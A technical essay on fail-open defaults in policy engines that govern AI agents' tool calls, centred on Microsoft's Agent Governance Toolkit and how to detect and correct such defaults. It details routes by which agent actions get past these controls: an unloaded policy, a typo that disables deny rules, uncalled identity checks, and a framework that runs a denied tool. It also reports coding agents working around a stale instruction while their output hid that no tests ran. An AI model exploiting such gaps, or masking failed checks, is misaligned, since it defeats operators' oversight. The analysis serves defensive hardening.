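Knowing how often teams reverse their recorded decisions would help, but a low rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose teams reversed 4% of their recorded decisions and 10% of their unrecorded ones. Recording the decisions might have discouraged teams from changing them, or teams might have recorded only the big decisions, which are hard to reverse anyway. The rate for unrecorded decisions would also be difficult to measure, because reversing one often leaves no trace.

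Studies differ on how often developers revise instruction files. In Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' collection, developers had modified 67% of the Claude Code files more than once, and about 60% of those for the other two tools. But of 100 later changes that the researchers read, 66 added instructions, 32 corrected existing ones and no more than 19 deleted any. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed after the first version. The difference may come from the samples, since Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues chose public repositories where coding agents were already contributing.

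Maintainers can be quick to fix a line that causes trouble. After Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to a new version of the React library, a file for coding agents still described the old version. The maintainers corrected it after 13 days. An unsafe default is less likely to be fixed this quickly, because allowing everything by default doesn't produce the visible errors that a wrong version number does.

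Coding agents are worse than people at correcting records. None of the agents in Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment repaired the outdated instruction, even when they noticed that other parts of the file were out of date. They worked around the problem and almost always completed the task, so someone who saw only the result would not have known anything was wrong. One reason is that the old test command often appeared to succeed. It found no tests, but the agents had shortened its output in a way that made the computer report no error. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the repaired code ran no tests.

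Mehtiyev and colleagues deliberately picked three lines that had survived later edits, one of them through 13, so their results don't measure how long stale lines last. The tasks were also ordinary bug fixes, and an agent told to review the documentation might well do better.

There is only weak evidence that recording a decision discourages people from reconsidering it. Status quo bias is well established, but it would also apply to an undocumented default. The evidence is stronger for coding agents, which follow a written instruction despite noticing that the code contradicts it.

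### How records can help

Someone could accept most of this and still want developers to write their defaults down, partly because a written record helps outsiders find conflicts. Anyone who reads Microsoft's specification can work out that a subfolder's policy may replace a default of deny with allow. If the developers had not written the rule down, an operator would have had to read the code, test it with suitable folders, or wait for an accident.

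Records can also entrench safe defaults. Under AegisAgent's ADR-0005, the gateway that authorises tool calls denies any unknown agent, tool or tool server. It also denies critical-risk actions by default and requires a person's approval for high-risk ones. An agent can use each approval only once.

The developers considered two alternatives and explained why they rejected them. Failing open when the gateway is unreachable would help attackers, as Microsoft also argues, because they might only have to wait for an outage. Allowing everything except a list of forbidden tools would make new tools easier to add, but it would mean trusting every unregistered tool. A future maintainer who disagrees can respond to these specific reasons.

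Records are probably more valuable for strict defaults than for permissive ones, because users mostly press for looser defaults. Users whose agents stop working will ask for the default to be relaxed, often one exception at a time. AegisAgent guards against this by requiring a deliberate, reviewed decision for any change, and by listing the rule in `CLAUDE.md` under a heading that ends with "do not weaken". Few users will ever press for a stricter default, so a record that makes a permissive default harder to change adds to the inertia already keeping it in place.

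Coding agents' obedience can also improve safety. GitHub's guidelines for agents that write agent software recommend an explicit list of permitted tools, and they give a policy that allows every tool as an example of what not to write. If the results for coding conventions also apply to policies, an agent with these guidelines should write a stricter policy than one that has only read the toolkit's quick start.

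A written rule in an instruction file doesn't enforce itself, however. Yan collected 481 `CLAUDE.md` files and identified 870 security-related instructions in them. By Yan's estimate, between 4% and 16% of such instructions had a matching control built into Claude Code that could enforce them, depending on how close a match had to be. "Do not run rails credentials" has one, because the software can block that exact command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" doesn't, because the built-in controls can't read the contents of a commit to look for secrets. The two sentences look equally firm in the file. (Yan's method found about two thirds of the security rules in the files, so the estimate covers only those.)

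AegisAgent's developers point out a similar limit in ADR-0005. Failing closed doesn't automatically extend to new code, so somebody has to apply the rule again whenever a feature introduces a new kind of unknown state.

Entrenching a strict default also has drawbacks. AegisAgent blocks high-risk actions during an outage, which its developers consider the right tradeoff for a security product. But this default could be a bad fit for an agent whose job is to shut down an overheating server. Maintainers who treat the rule as beyond discussion may be slow to notice such cases. Under the entrenchment argument, permissive defaults lead to the same failure.

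### Two projects with identical code

Suppose two policy engines have identical code, the same kinds of users and the same promise to block unauthorised actions. Both allow unlisted tools by default. The first engine's developers have recorded this default in an ADR and a tutorial, while the second engine's developers have written nothing about it. A user of each engine then asks its maintainers to change the default to deny.

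If only reliance matters, the two requests should be equally likely to succeed. Either change would break the same number of agents, so the maintainers would face the same complaints and have the same reasons to delay. Any consistent difference would have to come from the record.

Documenting the default could lead to a faster or slower fix. Users of the documented engine would probably discover the conflict sooner, because they only have to read about it. But its maintainers might reply that the engine works as documented, whereas maintainers of the undocumented engine might agree that they have a bug. Studies of real projects should therefore measure the time from release to first report separately from the time from report to fix, because combining them could hide both effects.

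Several other observations would help to separate the record from reliance:

| Observation | If only reliance matters | If the record matters |
|---|---|---|
| New versions in other languages, which have no users yet | equally likely to allow unlisted tools | more likely to do so if the default is documented |
| Reasons for refusing the change | broken agents and lost work | the ADR, the specification or a failing conformance test |
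| Coding agents' work after a fix to the code | no difference | the old default returns more often in the documented project |
| Growth in the number of users | changes become harder in both projects | the documented project starts out harder to change, and the gap narrows |

New versions are probably the cleanest test of whether writing a default down makes it harder to change, because they have no existing users to protect. Hyrum's law implies that once a project has thousands of users, somebody depends on the default whether or not it is documented, so documenting it should make the most difference while a project is small.

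Real projects also allow a rough before-and-after comparison. AegisAgent's defaults existed for about five months before anyone recorded them, and Microsoft wrote many of its ADRs retroactively. A researcher could compare how often people proposed changes to these defaults, and how often the proposals succeeded, before and after the defaults were recorded. Both projects were probably gaining users over the same period, so the comparison would also need some never-recorded defaults from the same projects.

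In the closest existing experiment, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (*The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, 2026) gave coding agents code that followed good practices, such as storing money as whole cents, and varied only the written standard that came with it. The researchers scored 3,385 decisions in 30 trials. The agents wrote the better form every time when the standard agreed with the code, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard demanded the worse form.

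No users depended on this code, so reliance can't explain any of the difference. The record had a large effect in both directions, and a correct standard was far better than none. This supports the entrenchment argument about permissive defaults and the opposing argument about strict ones. But Mohammadi and colleagues asked the agents to write new code, not to correct an existing default.

Researchers could test this more directly, at little cost, by giving coding agents a small policy engine that allows unlisted tools and asking them to make it match its stated purpose of blocking unauthorised actions. Half of the agents would also find an accepted ADR recording the allow default. If both groups changed the default equally often, the ADR would not be making agents less likely to change it, at least in that setting. Testing human maintainers would be slower and more expensive, and they might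 behave differently because they have to answer to users whose agents stop working after the change.

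## How conflicts between defaults and safety aims are found

Most checks of a policy engine can't detect a posture conflict, because they compare the code with a document that allows the same behavior. The table shows the results of applying six methods to the four faulty projects described earlier, whose developers all promise that the engine blocks every unapproved action. The posture test and the cross-document check are proposals, but developers already use the other four.

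| Method | What it compares | Code has left the documents behind | Documents are out of date | Two documents contradict each other | Documents and code contradict the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance test | code and specification | yes | yes | rarely | no |
| Language model checking ADRs | code and decision record | yes | yes | no | no |
| Policy linter | an operator's policy file and the required format | no | no | no | no |
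| Human review | whatever the reviewer reads | possibly | possibly | possibly | possibly |
| Posture test | code and promise | yes | no | no | yes |
| Cross-document check | documents, including the promise | no | no | yes | yes |

### Conformance tests

Microsoft's toolkit has 992 conformance tests, including 68 for its policy engine and 157 for its audit specification, according to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an online overview of the project.

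These tests are good at catching code that drifts from the specification. If a programmer accidentally made the engine allow calls after a crash, a test of section 16 should fail. But because the expected results come from the specification, the tests also enforce its unsafe defaults. A correct test of section 7.3 submits an action with no policy loaded and passes only if the engine allows it. If a developer makes the engine safer by having it deny that action, the test will fail.

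The Rust version has a similar test. In Microsoft's source code, `test_no_profile_allows_all` creates an engine without a policy, checks an action called "anything", and passes only if the engine allows it. Another test passes only if the engine allows `admin.delete`, which no rule covers. Anyone who changes either default has to change the test too. mosiddi (2026) explains in *Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents* that the toolkit's developers can't merge a change into the main branch until every applicable automated check passes.

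A test that expects a permissive default is easy to edit, and it makes the default visible. Searching a project's tests for every expected "allow" is probably the quickest way to find its permissive defaults, although the search won't show whether anyone promised stricter behavior.

In the Rust source, this search turns up a third case. If a program asks the engine to resolve a conflict between policies but supplies no decisions to choose from, the test expects the answer allow. Microsoft's specification treats this as a programming error and requires the engine to raise an error, so the Rust test protects behaviour that violates the specification. Yet Microsoft lists the Rust version as conformant at the baseline level, which covers the policy engine. The published instructions run Python test files against Python packages and don't explain how anyone tested the Rust version. (The listing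 and the source may also belong to different releases.)

Writing tests can occasionally expose a contradiction in a specification. Suppose a programmer wrote one test for section 14.3 and another for 16.1, both using the same unreachable OPA server. If the default were "allow", no engine could pass both tests. Microsoft lists the Python version under all nine test files, so the suite presumably doesn't contain such a pair.

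### Language models that check decision records

Language models can read design decisions written in prose, which ordinary code checkers can't do. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, published in February 2026, tested how well four models could tell whether code follows an architectural decision record (ADR).

The researchers started from Buchgeher and colleagues' 921 repositories. They kept large, active projects whose ADRs followed a recognisable template, which left 980 ADRs from 109 projects. One ADR can contain several decisions, so a model split the ADRs into 1,471 decisions. The researchers treated 1,317 of these as accepted, including those marked "proposed", so some apparent violations may be decisions that nobody had implemented yet.

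For each decision, a search program retrieved the five code snippets closest to it in meaning. A model called Marco-o1 used these snippets to judge whether the code complied with the decision, didn't comply, or was insufficient to tell. Three other models gave their own verdicts after receiving the same material and Marco-o1's answer. Human experts then checked a sample of 305 decisions.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Share of real violations it found | Share of its reported violations that were real |
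|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 | 91.1% | 87.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3 | 90.4% | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 85.2% | 76.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.6% | 87.3% |

On average, a pair of models agreed on 83% of the 1,317 decisions. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.724. Both figures are probably a bit high, because the three validators received Marco-o1's answer before giving their own. The experts also assessed the models' explanations instead of working blind, which could have made them more lenient.

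Between them, the models misjudged 92 of the 305 decisions. The researchers sorted these by the type of decision:

- 39 concerned infrastructure or deployment
- 24 stated a broad principle or intention
- 16 concerned how parts of the system interact
- 9 contained complicated logic or conditions
- 4 depended on context, such as behaviour visible only when the software runs

The models most often erred by misreading the decision's wording or logic (41 cases), for example by treating partial compliance as full compliance. They also failed to infer context that the code didn't supply (26 cases), lacked technical knowledge (17), or made unsupported assumptions (8).

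The two largest groups are a problem for checking defaults this way, because a default is often in a deployment setting, and "fail closed" is a broad principle until somebody lists the cases it covers. But the researchers don't report how many decisions of each type were in the sample, so the error rate for these types may be no higher than for the others.

The models also had trouble identifying cases where the code was insufficient. Three of them found only 64% to 69%. Llama 3.1 found 92%, but it gave this verdict so often that only 58% of those verdicts were correct. The instructions didn't help, because Marco-o1 had to report non-compliance if none of the five snippets showed any trace of the decision. A default may take up a single line in a project of 30,000 lines or more, and if the search misses that line, the model may report a violation that doesn't exist.

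All four models are small (7.6 to 14.8 billion parameters), and newer ones would probably do better. Even a better model wouldn't find a posture conflict with this method, because code that follows an unsafe ADR is correctly judged compliant.

### Policy linters and checks before merging

A linter is a program that looks for mistakes in a file without running it. Microsoft added one for policy files in version 2.3.0 of the toolkit, on 26 March 2026. mosiddi illustrates the need for such checks with the example of a developer who commits a policy with a typo that silently disables every deny rule. The agent then runs unprotected until somebody notices.

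The post doesn't show the typo, but under the May draft one missing letter could be enough:

```yaml
name: production
rule:                # should be "rules"
  - name: block-delete
    condition: {field: tool_name, operator: eq, value: delete_backups}
    action: deny
```

In Microsoft's specification, the `rules` field is optional and defaults to an empty list, and software must ignore fields it doesn't recognise. An engine that follows both clauses would presumably load this file without an error, find no rules, and allow `delete_backups`. The Rust engine has a similar weakness. It skips any rule whose `type` it doesn't recognise, so misspelling `capability` as `capabilty` disables the rule.

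The toolkit's `validate-policy` check runs on the developer's computer before each commit. According to mosiddi, it looks for required fields, valid operators and a correct structure. It might not catch the typo above, since `rules` isn't a required field. The check has to reject unknown field names to catch it, even though the engine must accept them. That would be sensible, because fixing a file rejected before a commit takes the developer a minute, while an engine that rejected unknown fields might stop working whenever somebody used a newer policy format.

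The checks also have to cover the right files. The check on the developer's computer covers names containing "polic", and a later check, which runs when somebody changes a policy, covers names containing "policy". But the specification requires folder-level policies to be called `governance.yaml` or `governance.yml`. Unless the patterns also match folder names, both checks would miss the billing team's policy and the tutorial's `strict.yaml`.

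Developers can bypass the first check, for instance by editing a file on GitHub's website, so Microsoft repeats the validation later. It also suggests that teams set the checks to only warn for the first week and to block commits with invalid policies from the second week.

A linter examines an operator's policy, not the engine, so it finds none of the four mismatches in the table. It can still make the engine's default matter less. For example, a rule requiring every policy to state its own default would flag the billing team's file. The rule wouldn't help an operator who has loaded no policy, because there would be no file to check.

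Teams can also test a policy's behavior with the toolkit's `policy-evaluate` command, which takes a policy and a description of a call and returns the decision. A team could describe a call to a tool that no rule mentions and stop the build if the decision is `allow`. A similar test for `delete_backups` would catch the `rule` typo whether or not the linter flags it.

### Audits, outside reviewers and bug reports

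A human reviewer can in principle find all four mismatches, because a person can compare any two things. In practice, reviewers mostly find the kinds of fault they are looking for.

Microsoft announced the toolkit on 2 April 2026. Version 3.0.2, dated the same day, fixed 29 findings from a security audit. The summary lists hardcoded passwords, build scripts open to injection, unpinned dependencies and the safety of the Rust code when it crashes. It omits the allow default, although a comment in the Rust code already documented that the engine allows all actions when no policy is loaded. The comment is in both *agentmesh 0.1.1*, an early release, and *agentmesh 3.0.2*, which has the same version number as the audit fixes. The auditors may have read it and concluded that the default was intentional.

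The dates also show that the default came before Microsoft's recorded decision to fail closed, which Microsoft dates to 10 April. Whoever recorded that decision could have looked for existing behaviour that contradicted it. Periculo's outside testers identified the risk of a missing policy. The default has been in the Rust code since at least version 0.1.1 and is still in the source published under the newer name `agent_governance`.

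Another outsider, flyingpenguin, found a different gap by reading the code of all five language versions. *Authentication Bypass in Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit at 573f989* reports that the toolkit has functions for verifying an agent's identity but that its production code never calls them. The functions pass their tests because each test calls them directly. flyingpenguin recommends sending an unsigned request to the running system to see whether it is rejected. Here the code falls short of the documents, and a reader who looked only at the security functions would have missed the gap.

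The maintainers had already fixed faults of this sort. In version 1.1.0, on 8 March 2026, they connected the list of revoked credentials to the check that was supposed to use it. A week later they fixed a bug that let invalid numbers bypass an organisation-wide kill switch. The Microsoft changelog lists the issue numbers, 82 and 272, but not who noticed the problems. Version 1.0.0 came out on 4 March, so both faults were fixed within 11 days of the first release, although some of the code is older.

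Developers can also audit their own promise. EPIC28's *Why Raucle's gate actually holds* (2026) describes a security review of the company's own open-source tool, Raucle, which checks agents' tool calls. The review found three ways for the tool to fail open:

- Raucle denied a call by raising an exception, but LangChain, the framework running the agent, logged the exception as a warning and ran the tool anyway.
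- If a call lacked a required argument, the scanner received an empty string, found nothing wrong with it, and allowed the call.
- Raucle checked the expiry date of a permission only when issuing it, so an agent in a long session could keep using an expired one.

EPIC28 doesn't report how long these faults had existed. It argues that such faults survive because they don't show up in demonstrations, unit tests or dashboards. The company sells security reviews, so it benefits from presenting the problem as common. But it published three faults in its own product, which is good evidence that the problem is real.

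SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-62676* describes another case, in which omnigent's policy engine allowed commands it didn't recognise until pull request 389 reversed the default in version 0.3.0.

In every account where the person who noticed the problem is identified, it was a security specialist or one of the tool's own developers. None of the accounts includes a complaint from an ordinary user, which is what we would expect from Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about unnoticed permissions. But these are only a handful of cases that somebody chose to publish, and less public reports from users may well exist.

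Threat modelling, in which a team lists what could go wrong and what should prevent it, is the human method best suited to finding posture conflicts because it starts from the outcomes people want to avoid. Going through the conditions one by one would make a team more likely to find problems like failed backends, which Microsoft's threat model misses.

### A posture test

A posture test does this systematically. Before looking at the specification or the code, somebody works out what the public promise implies for each of the seven conditions in which a default decides. A program then creates each condition in each language version and reports every call that goes through:

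```text
promise = "deny unless the engine has determined
           that the action is permitted"

for version in [Python, TypeScript, Rust, Go, .NET]:
    for condition in seven_conditions:
        expected = implied_by(promise, condition)
                   # deny, allow or unclear
        agent = new_agent(version, tool = harmless_test_tool)
        create(condition, agent)
        agent.call(harmless_test_tool)
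        if harmless_test_tool.ran:
            report(version, condition, expected)
```

Seven conditions, each in five versions, make 35 cases. The report includes calls that the promise permits or doesn't clearly cover, so that the maintainers have to decide whether they intended each one.

The program checks whether the tool ran, not just whether the engine's output was correct. In the LangChain case, Raucle's engine returned the correct result, but the tool ran anyway. EPIC28's test for that fault also sends a forbidden call through LangChain itself and checks that the tool never runs.

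The expected answers need the most care. The *Fail-closed behavior guide* of another open-source project is a good model because it lists, for each condition, what the software blocks, what still works and why. For instance, if somebody freezes an agent, the software denies all its tool calls, even read-only ones, because containment has to be total.

For Microsoft's toolkit, the promise in the pseudocode is a paraphrase of the second half of section 16.1. The table compares that promise with what the Rust source appears to do. These results come from reading one source file, so the toolkit could behave differently when run.

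| Condition | Implied by the promise | Rust source |
|---|---|---|
| No rule matches | unclear | allow |
| Nobody has loaded a policy | deny | allow |
| The engine cannot parse a policy | deny | allow, if the host continues after the error |
| A rule names a field that the call lacks | deny, if the engine needs the field to decide | allow, unless another rule applies |
| The evaluator throws an exception | deny | no answer, so the outcome depends on the host |
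| An external policy service fails | deny | no external services in this file |
| The allowlist is empty | unclear | allow, unless another rule applies |

The most serious result is for a policy that the engine cannot parse, because the specification explicitly requires a denial in that case. When loading fails, the Rust engine returns an error to the host and leaves its own state unchanged. A new engine therefore still has no policy, and it allows everything if the host ignores the error. A careful host would stop at the error, but the specification's requirement applies to the engine.

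The source code also has no setting for the default action. Its policy format contains only a version, an agent and a list of policies, and the standard Rust library for reading such files ignores extra fields unless configured to reject them. An operator who adds `defaults` with the action deny would probably see no error and get no protection. A final rule that denies every action would work instead.

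A posture test can miss failures in connections that nobody tests. The toolkit supports more than 20 agent frameworks, and each could mishandle a denial as LangChain did. Testing 20 of them in all seven conditions would take 140 cases. The seven conditions also leave out the billing team's inherited default and Raucle's expired permissions, so maintainers should add a case whenever a reviewer finds a new way for a call to get through.

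The test also depends on developers reading the promise honestly, since one who likes the allow default can mark an awkward case "unclear". The program reports only calls that run, so it misses calls that the engine wrongly blocks, such as an agent's attempt to shut down an overheating server.

Its largest gap is that it doesn't cover the design documents. If the code denies a call that the specification requires it to allow, the report doesn't show the conflict, and the unsafe default can return in the next language version.

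### Comparing documents with each other

A cross-document check would fill this gap without running any code. A reviewer collects every statement about what the engine does in each condition, from the launch post to the specification, and records the outcome, the source and whether the statement is binding. The reviewer then compares each pair of documents on each condition. Six documents form 15 pairs, so seven conditions require at most 105 comparisons, which one person could do in a day or two.

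For a failed external rule system, the list would show "deny" from ADR 0013, "deny" from section 16.1 and "the default action" from section 14.3. The conflict is obvious when these entries are listed together, but much harder to see when they are in two documents, one of which has more than 20 sections.

Even the basic list of answers that the engine may give differs between the toolkit's documents:

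| Source | Possible decisions |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, policy engine specification | allow, deny, audit, block |
| Microsoft, conformance requirements | allow, deny, modify, step up, defer |
| Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* | allow, deny, escalate, warn |
| Microsoft, Rust source code | allow, deny, requires approval, rate limit |

Only "allow" and "deny" appear in all four sets. The conformance page requires exactly the five values it lists and cites section 6 of the policy engine specification as their source, but that section defines a different set. An engine that returns "audit" therefore follows the policy engine specification but breaks the conformance requirement. The audit specification does not list "audit" as an outcome, so a programmer who has to log that decision might reasonably choose "warn".

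The audit specification also conflicts with itself. Microsoft requires the software to capture every event relevant to governance, but when the queue of unsaved events reaches its limit (1,024 by default), the software must drop the oldest. Dropping events is defensible, because the alternative is to delay the engine's decisions, and the specification requires the software to count the dropped events. But an auditor who has read only the requirement to capture every event won't expect records to be missing.

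A language model could do much of the collecting. The ADR study suggests it would handle explicit clauses well and broad principles less well, so a person should first turn a principle such as "fails closed" into a list of conditions. A person also has to review the results, since many of the reported conflicts will be exceptions that the maintainers have already disclosed.

Automated checks can also miss a posture conflict because they usually run when somebody changes the code or a policy, and the conflict can begin with an edit to a launch post or download page. To catch such a conflict, the project would have to keep its public promises in the same repository as the code or run the check on a schedule.

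## How an established default is changed

If the maintainers of Microsoft's toolkit decided that the engine should deny any call that no rule covers, the code change could be as small as replacing "allow" with "deny". But the old default is also in a binding specification, conformance tests, sample policies and other people's policy files. Any of these could bring it back or keep it in force for some users.

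### The correction step by step

The maintainers would start by writing a decision record. A new record normally supersedes an old one, but this would be the first for this default, because nobody has recorded why the engine allows unlisted tools. ADR 0013 could stay, since it already commits Microsoft to denying on errors. If a project has an accepted record of the old default and nobody marks it as superseded, a later maintainer or coding agent may mistake the new default for a bug and change the code back.

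Other old documents need attention too. The changelog for agentic-workflows-v2, a small platform for running agents, describes three ways to handle them. The developers deleted a migration plan that contradicted a decision record, added archive headers to old plans so that readers wouldn't mistake unticked boxes for pending work, and put a "stale" banner on a page they didn't want to rewrite without enough information. The banner takes a minute to add and links to the current documents.

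The next step is to amend the specification, in more than one clause. Section 3.2 of Microsoft's May draft sets the default for policy files that omit one, but section 7.3 requires the engine to allow everything when no policy is loaded. If the maintainers amended only section 3.2, the engine would deny unlisted tools for operators with a policy but allow everything for operators without one. If they amended neither section, the next version written from the specification would restore the old default.

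Then the tests written for the old default have to change, or a programmer in a hurry might undo the correction to make them pass. The toolkit's tests have apparently lagged behind stricter code before. Microsoft's notes for version 3.6.0 list a change that made session isolation fail closed, and a higher-numbered change that "aligned" the isolation tests with the fail-closed implementation. Agent Control Specification's *AGENTS.md*, the contributor instructions for the policy layer that Microsoft is adopting, requires anyone who changes a contract shared by several language versions to also update the test cases those versions share.

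The code change has to reach all five languages. If the maintainers forgot the Go version, for example, a company that runs agents in Go and Python would get opposite results for the same tool. The Rust engine would also need a new setting, because its operators currently have no way to choose a default.

The quick start in the toolkit's README blocks `execute_code` and `delete_file`, and explicitly sets the default to `ALLOW`. Changing the engine's default wouldn't affect anyone who copied this sample, because their own file sets the default. If the maintainers replaced `ALLOW` with `DENY` in the sample, they would also have to add a rule allowing `web_search`, which the sample later checks and which is meant to be allowed, but which no current rule covers.

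Existing users need a warning before the new default stops their agents from working. The audit log shows which tool calls were allowed only by default, so the warning can list those tools. Users can start from that list when they write the missing allow rules, though it will leave out any tool that the agent needs only once a year.

The last step is to release the change. The agentic-workflows-v2 developers disabled six file tools unless the operator has named a folder for them, and disabled all shell commands except those the operator lists. They updated the sample configuration file at the same time. But the changelog lists these changes as unreleased, after version 0.3.0 of 22 April 2026, so anyone who installed that version would still get the old defaults.

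Release notes can also omit a change. The toolkit's .NET package for MCP servers now requires an authenticated agent identity by default. On the page for version 4.0.0, Microsoft explains how to turn this requirement off during migration. But Microsoft left the change out of the general notes for release 4.0.0, where it labels only the merging of the Python packages as breaking.

### Four strategies and their costs

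Maintainers can reverse a default immediately, announce the change and wait, apply the new default only to new installations, or replace the whole component. To roughly estimate how much these options differ, suppose that 500 teams use an engine with an unsafe default, 20 more start every month, no team leaves, and all teams upgrade on the day of a release. One team running the unsafe default for one month counts as one team-month of exposure.

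| Strategy | Who does most of the work | Team-months of exposure in two years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | nobody | 17,760 |
| Immediate reversal | existing teams, all at once | 0 |
| Six months' warning, then reversal | existing teams, when it suits them | 3,360 |
| New default for new installations only | new teams | 12,000 |
| Replacement, with the old engine switched off after a year | existing teams and the maintainers | 6,000 |

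In the third row, 500 teams are exposed for six months, and 120 newcomers are exposed for an average of three months. The last row assumes that newcomers start on the replacement and that existing teams wait until the final day.

Immediate reversal looks unbeatable here only because the calculation assumes that every team upgrades. Teams that expect a release to break their agents may delay upgrading. If 100 of the 500 waited a year, they would add 1,200 team-months and miss every other security fix released in that time.

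Maintainers can also combine strategies by giving new installations the new default immediately and existing teams six months' warning. This reduces exposure from 3,360 to 3,000 team-months. The reduction is small, but it takes almost no extra work because new users have no policies to rewrite.

### Immediate reversal in pilot-protocol

pilot-protocol is networking software for AI agents. Its policy engine gives an allow or deny answer for three kinds of event, which pkg.go.dev, the documentation site for Go packages, lists as incoming connections, outgoing connections and datagrams (single messages sent without a connection). If a rule caused an error, the engine allowed the event. The line responsible had the comment "fail open on error", so somebody had evidently done this on purpose.

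On 29 May 2026, the pull request *fix(policy): gate eval error fails-closed by default (PILOT-262)* (matthew-pilot, 2026) proposed reversing the default so that a gate evaluation error leads to a denial. It adds a `fail_closed` field to the policy file and treats a missing field as true, so operators would get the safer behaviour without editing anything. Those who need the old behaviour could set the field to false. Of the 114 changed lines, 70 are in a test file. One test checks that an error now leads to a denial, and another checks that the old behaviour still works when the field is false.

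matthew-pilot rates the risk as low, because the new default is safer and the old one remains available. That is true of the risk of an attack. The risk of an outage is harder to judge, since an operator whose rules have been failing unnoticed would lose those connections on upgrading. One release that only reported the errors would have told such operators what to fix.

The new `fail_closed` field also does less than its name suggests, because it changes the outcome only for the three events that get an allow or deny answer. For other events, the engine skips a broken rule in both modes, and the field affects only what the engine logs or reports. The engine can give an instruction to evict a peer from the network, so if a rule for evicting a misbehaving peer causes an error, that peer presumably stays even when `fail_closed` is true.

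On 1 June the pull request was still open. It had passed both automated checks, but nobody had reviewed it, and the only follow-up comments were automated, mostly from matthew-pilot's own account. Three days is too short to accuse the maintainers of neglect, but every user still had the old default while the fix was pending.

An option to restore the old behaviour is safer if its label makes the risk obvious. Strands Agents lets developers choose what happens when a policy check throws an error. By default, the framework re-raises the error, which stops the action. To let the action continue, developers must choose `proceed`, which the documentation marks in bold as fail-open.

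### Warnings and previews

In version 2.2.0, released on 17 March 2026, Microsoft deprecated `create_default_policies()`, the function that supplies the toolkit's built-in policies. When called, the function now prints a warning that directs developers to `create_policies_from_config()`, which loads policies from a file they choose. The same release included ten sample files, for purposes such as read-only database access and detecting personal data.

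The warning is a good way to make people choose their rules deliberately, but it doesn't change the engine's default action and may expose more people to it. A developer who removes the old function call and forgets to load a file has no policy at all, so under section 7.3 the engine allows every action. Correcting section 7.3 before issuing the warning would have been safer. The changelog entry also gives no date for removing the function, so developers can ignore the warning indefinitely.

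Cerbos, another policy engine, offers its users much better preparation. Olivier (2026), in *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0*, describes a strict mode that the company released on 13 August. Previously, if a condition caused an error, for instance by naming an unknown field, Cerbos logged the error and treated the condition as unmet. This does no harm in a rule that allows something, because Cerbos denies whatever no rule allows. In a rule that denies something, the same error removes the block. (Microsoft's May draft has a similar weakness with missing fields.)

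In strict mode, Cerbos denies the affected action instead. An error in one variable blocks only the actions whose conditions use that variable. Operators can run their policy tests under the strict rules before turning on strict mode. If they enabled the error log that came with the previous version, they already have a list of conditions to fix.

Strict mode is off by default, however, and Olivier gives no date for changing that. Strict mode therefore won't break anyone's policies when they upgrade, but it won't protect users who haven't heard of it either. New users also start with the permissive behaviour. Cerbos has put most of a warning period in place without committing to change the default at the end of it.

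Open Policy Agent (OPA) changed an unsafe default in version 1.0, released in December 2024. Its server used to accept connections on every network interface of its machine, so an operator who hadn't set up authentication or a firewall might let strangers query or change the policies. The server now accepts connections only from the same machine, unless the operator sets a different address to allow remote access. Late 0.x releases had a `--v1-compatible` option for trying the new behaviour in advance.

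The change caused the most trouble for people who run OPA in its own container, because programs in other containers could no longer reach it until somebody set the address. They would usually have noticed quickly, since their requests failed. But the safer default could create a new danger when OPA is used with the toolkit. If the toolkit's engine consults an OPA server in another container, and the operator upgrades OPA without setting the address, every query fails and the engine may fall back to "allow", as it may in any OPA outage.

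### A new default for new installations

Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers, changed a default much like those in policy engines. Kubernetes can send a proposed change to a cluster to an outside service, called an admission webhook, for approval. A setting named `failurePolicy` determines what happens if the webhook doesn't respond. In the `v1beta1` version of the programming interface, the default was `Ignore`, so the change went ahead unchecked. In `v1`, which arrived with Kubernetes 1.16 in September 2019, the default is `Fail`, so Kubernetes rejects the change.

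The developers kept both versions of the interface until Kubernetes 1.22, in August 2021, so users had almost two years to move. The old default lasted longer in existing clusters, because Kubernetes stores default values in each webhook's configuration. A webhook created with `Ignore` kept that setting after the upgrade. This avoided unexpected changes to running systems, but it also means that operators have to check each webhook, since running a recent version of Kubernetes doesn't guarantee that all of them fail closed.

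Under `Fail`, if a webhook that approves new containers crashes, Kubernetes may refuse to start its replacement. Operators usually avoid this by exempting the webhook's own part of the cluster from the check. A policy engine for agents would need a similar exemption if an agent's job included restarting the engine.

The toolkit could do the equivalent by tying the new default to the `version` field in policy files. Files marked 1.0 could keep allow, while files marked 2.0 would get deny. But a file that omits the field counts as version 1.0, and an operator who has loaded no policy has no version number at all, so this strategy would leave that most dangerous case unchanged.

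### Replacing the component

Microsoft has announced that the next version of the toolkit will leave policy decisions to the Agent Control Specification (ACS). Agent OS will remain as the host, according to Microsoft's page for the package. A replacement like this can change many defaults at once, because users have to adapt their software anyway.

ACS is stricter about failures. In one step of Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, the reader edits the manifest, or configuration file, so that the setting for the tool's name points to a field that doesn't exist, and ACS denies the call.

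This protection covers the manifest's own settings but not necessarily the fields that a rule uses. The tutorial's policy blocks email to addresses ending in `@example.net` by checking the `to` argument. In Rego, the tutorial's policy language, a rule that refers to a missing value doesn't apply. If another version of the email tool used `recipient` instead of `to`, the rule wouldn't match, and the sample's default of allow would permit the email.

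Microsoft is less clear about what happens when no policy is attached. A host can call ACS at eight points in an agent's work, such as before a tool call or the final answer, and the manifest assigns a policy to each point it lists. The Agent Governance Toolkit's overview of ACS states that runtime failures result in a denial, but it doesn't specify whether an unlisted point counts as a runtime failure.

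The examples suggest that an unlisted point does not lead to a denial. Microsoft's example manifest in the overview lists only the point before a tool call, but *Agent Control Specification Python SDK* describes a function, `run_tool()`, that calls ACS both before and after the tool call. If unlisted points led to a denial, a host that used this function with that manifest would block the result of every tool. This is an inference from documentation, and a short test would settle it. A missing manifest should be easier to notice than an unlisted point, because the standard way to start ACS is to load a manifest from a file.

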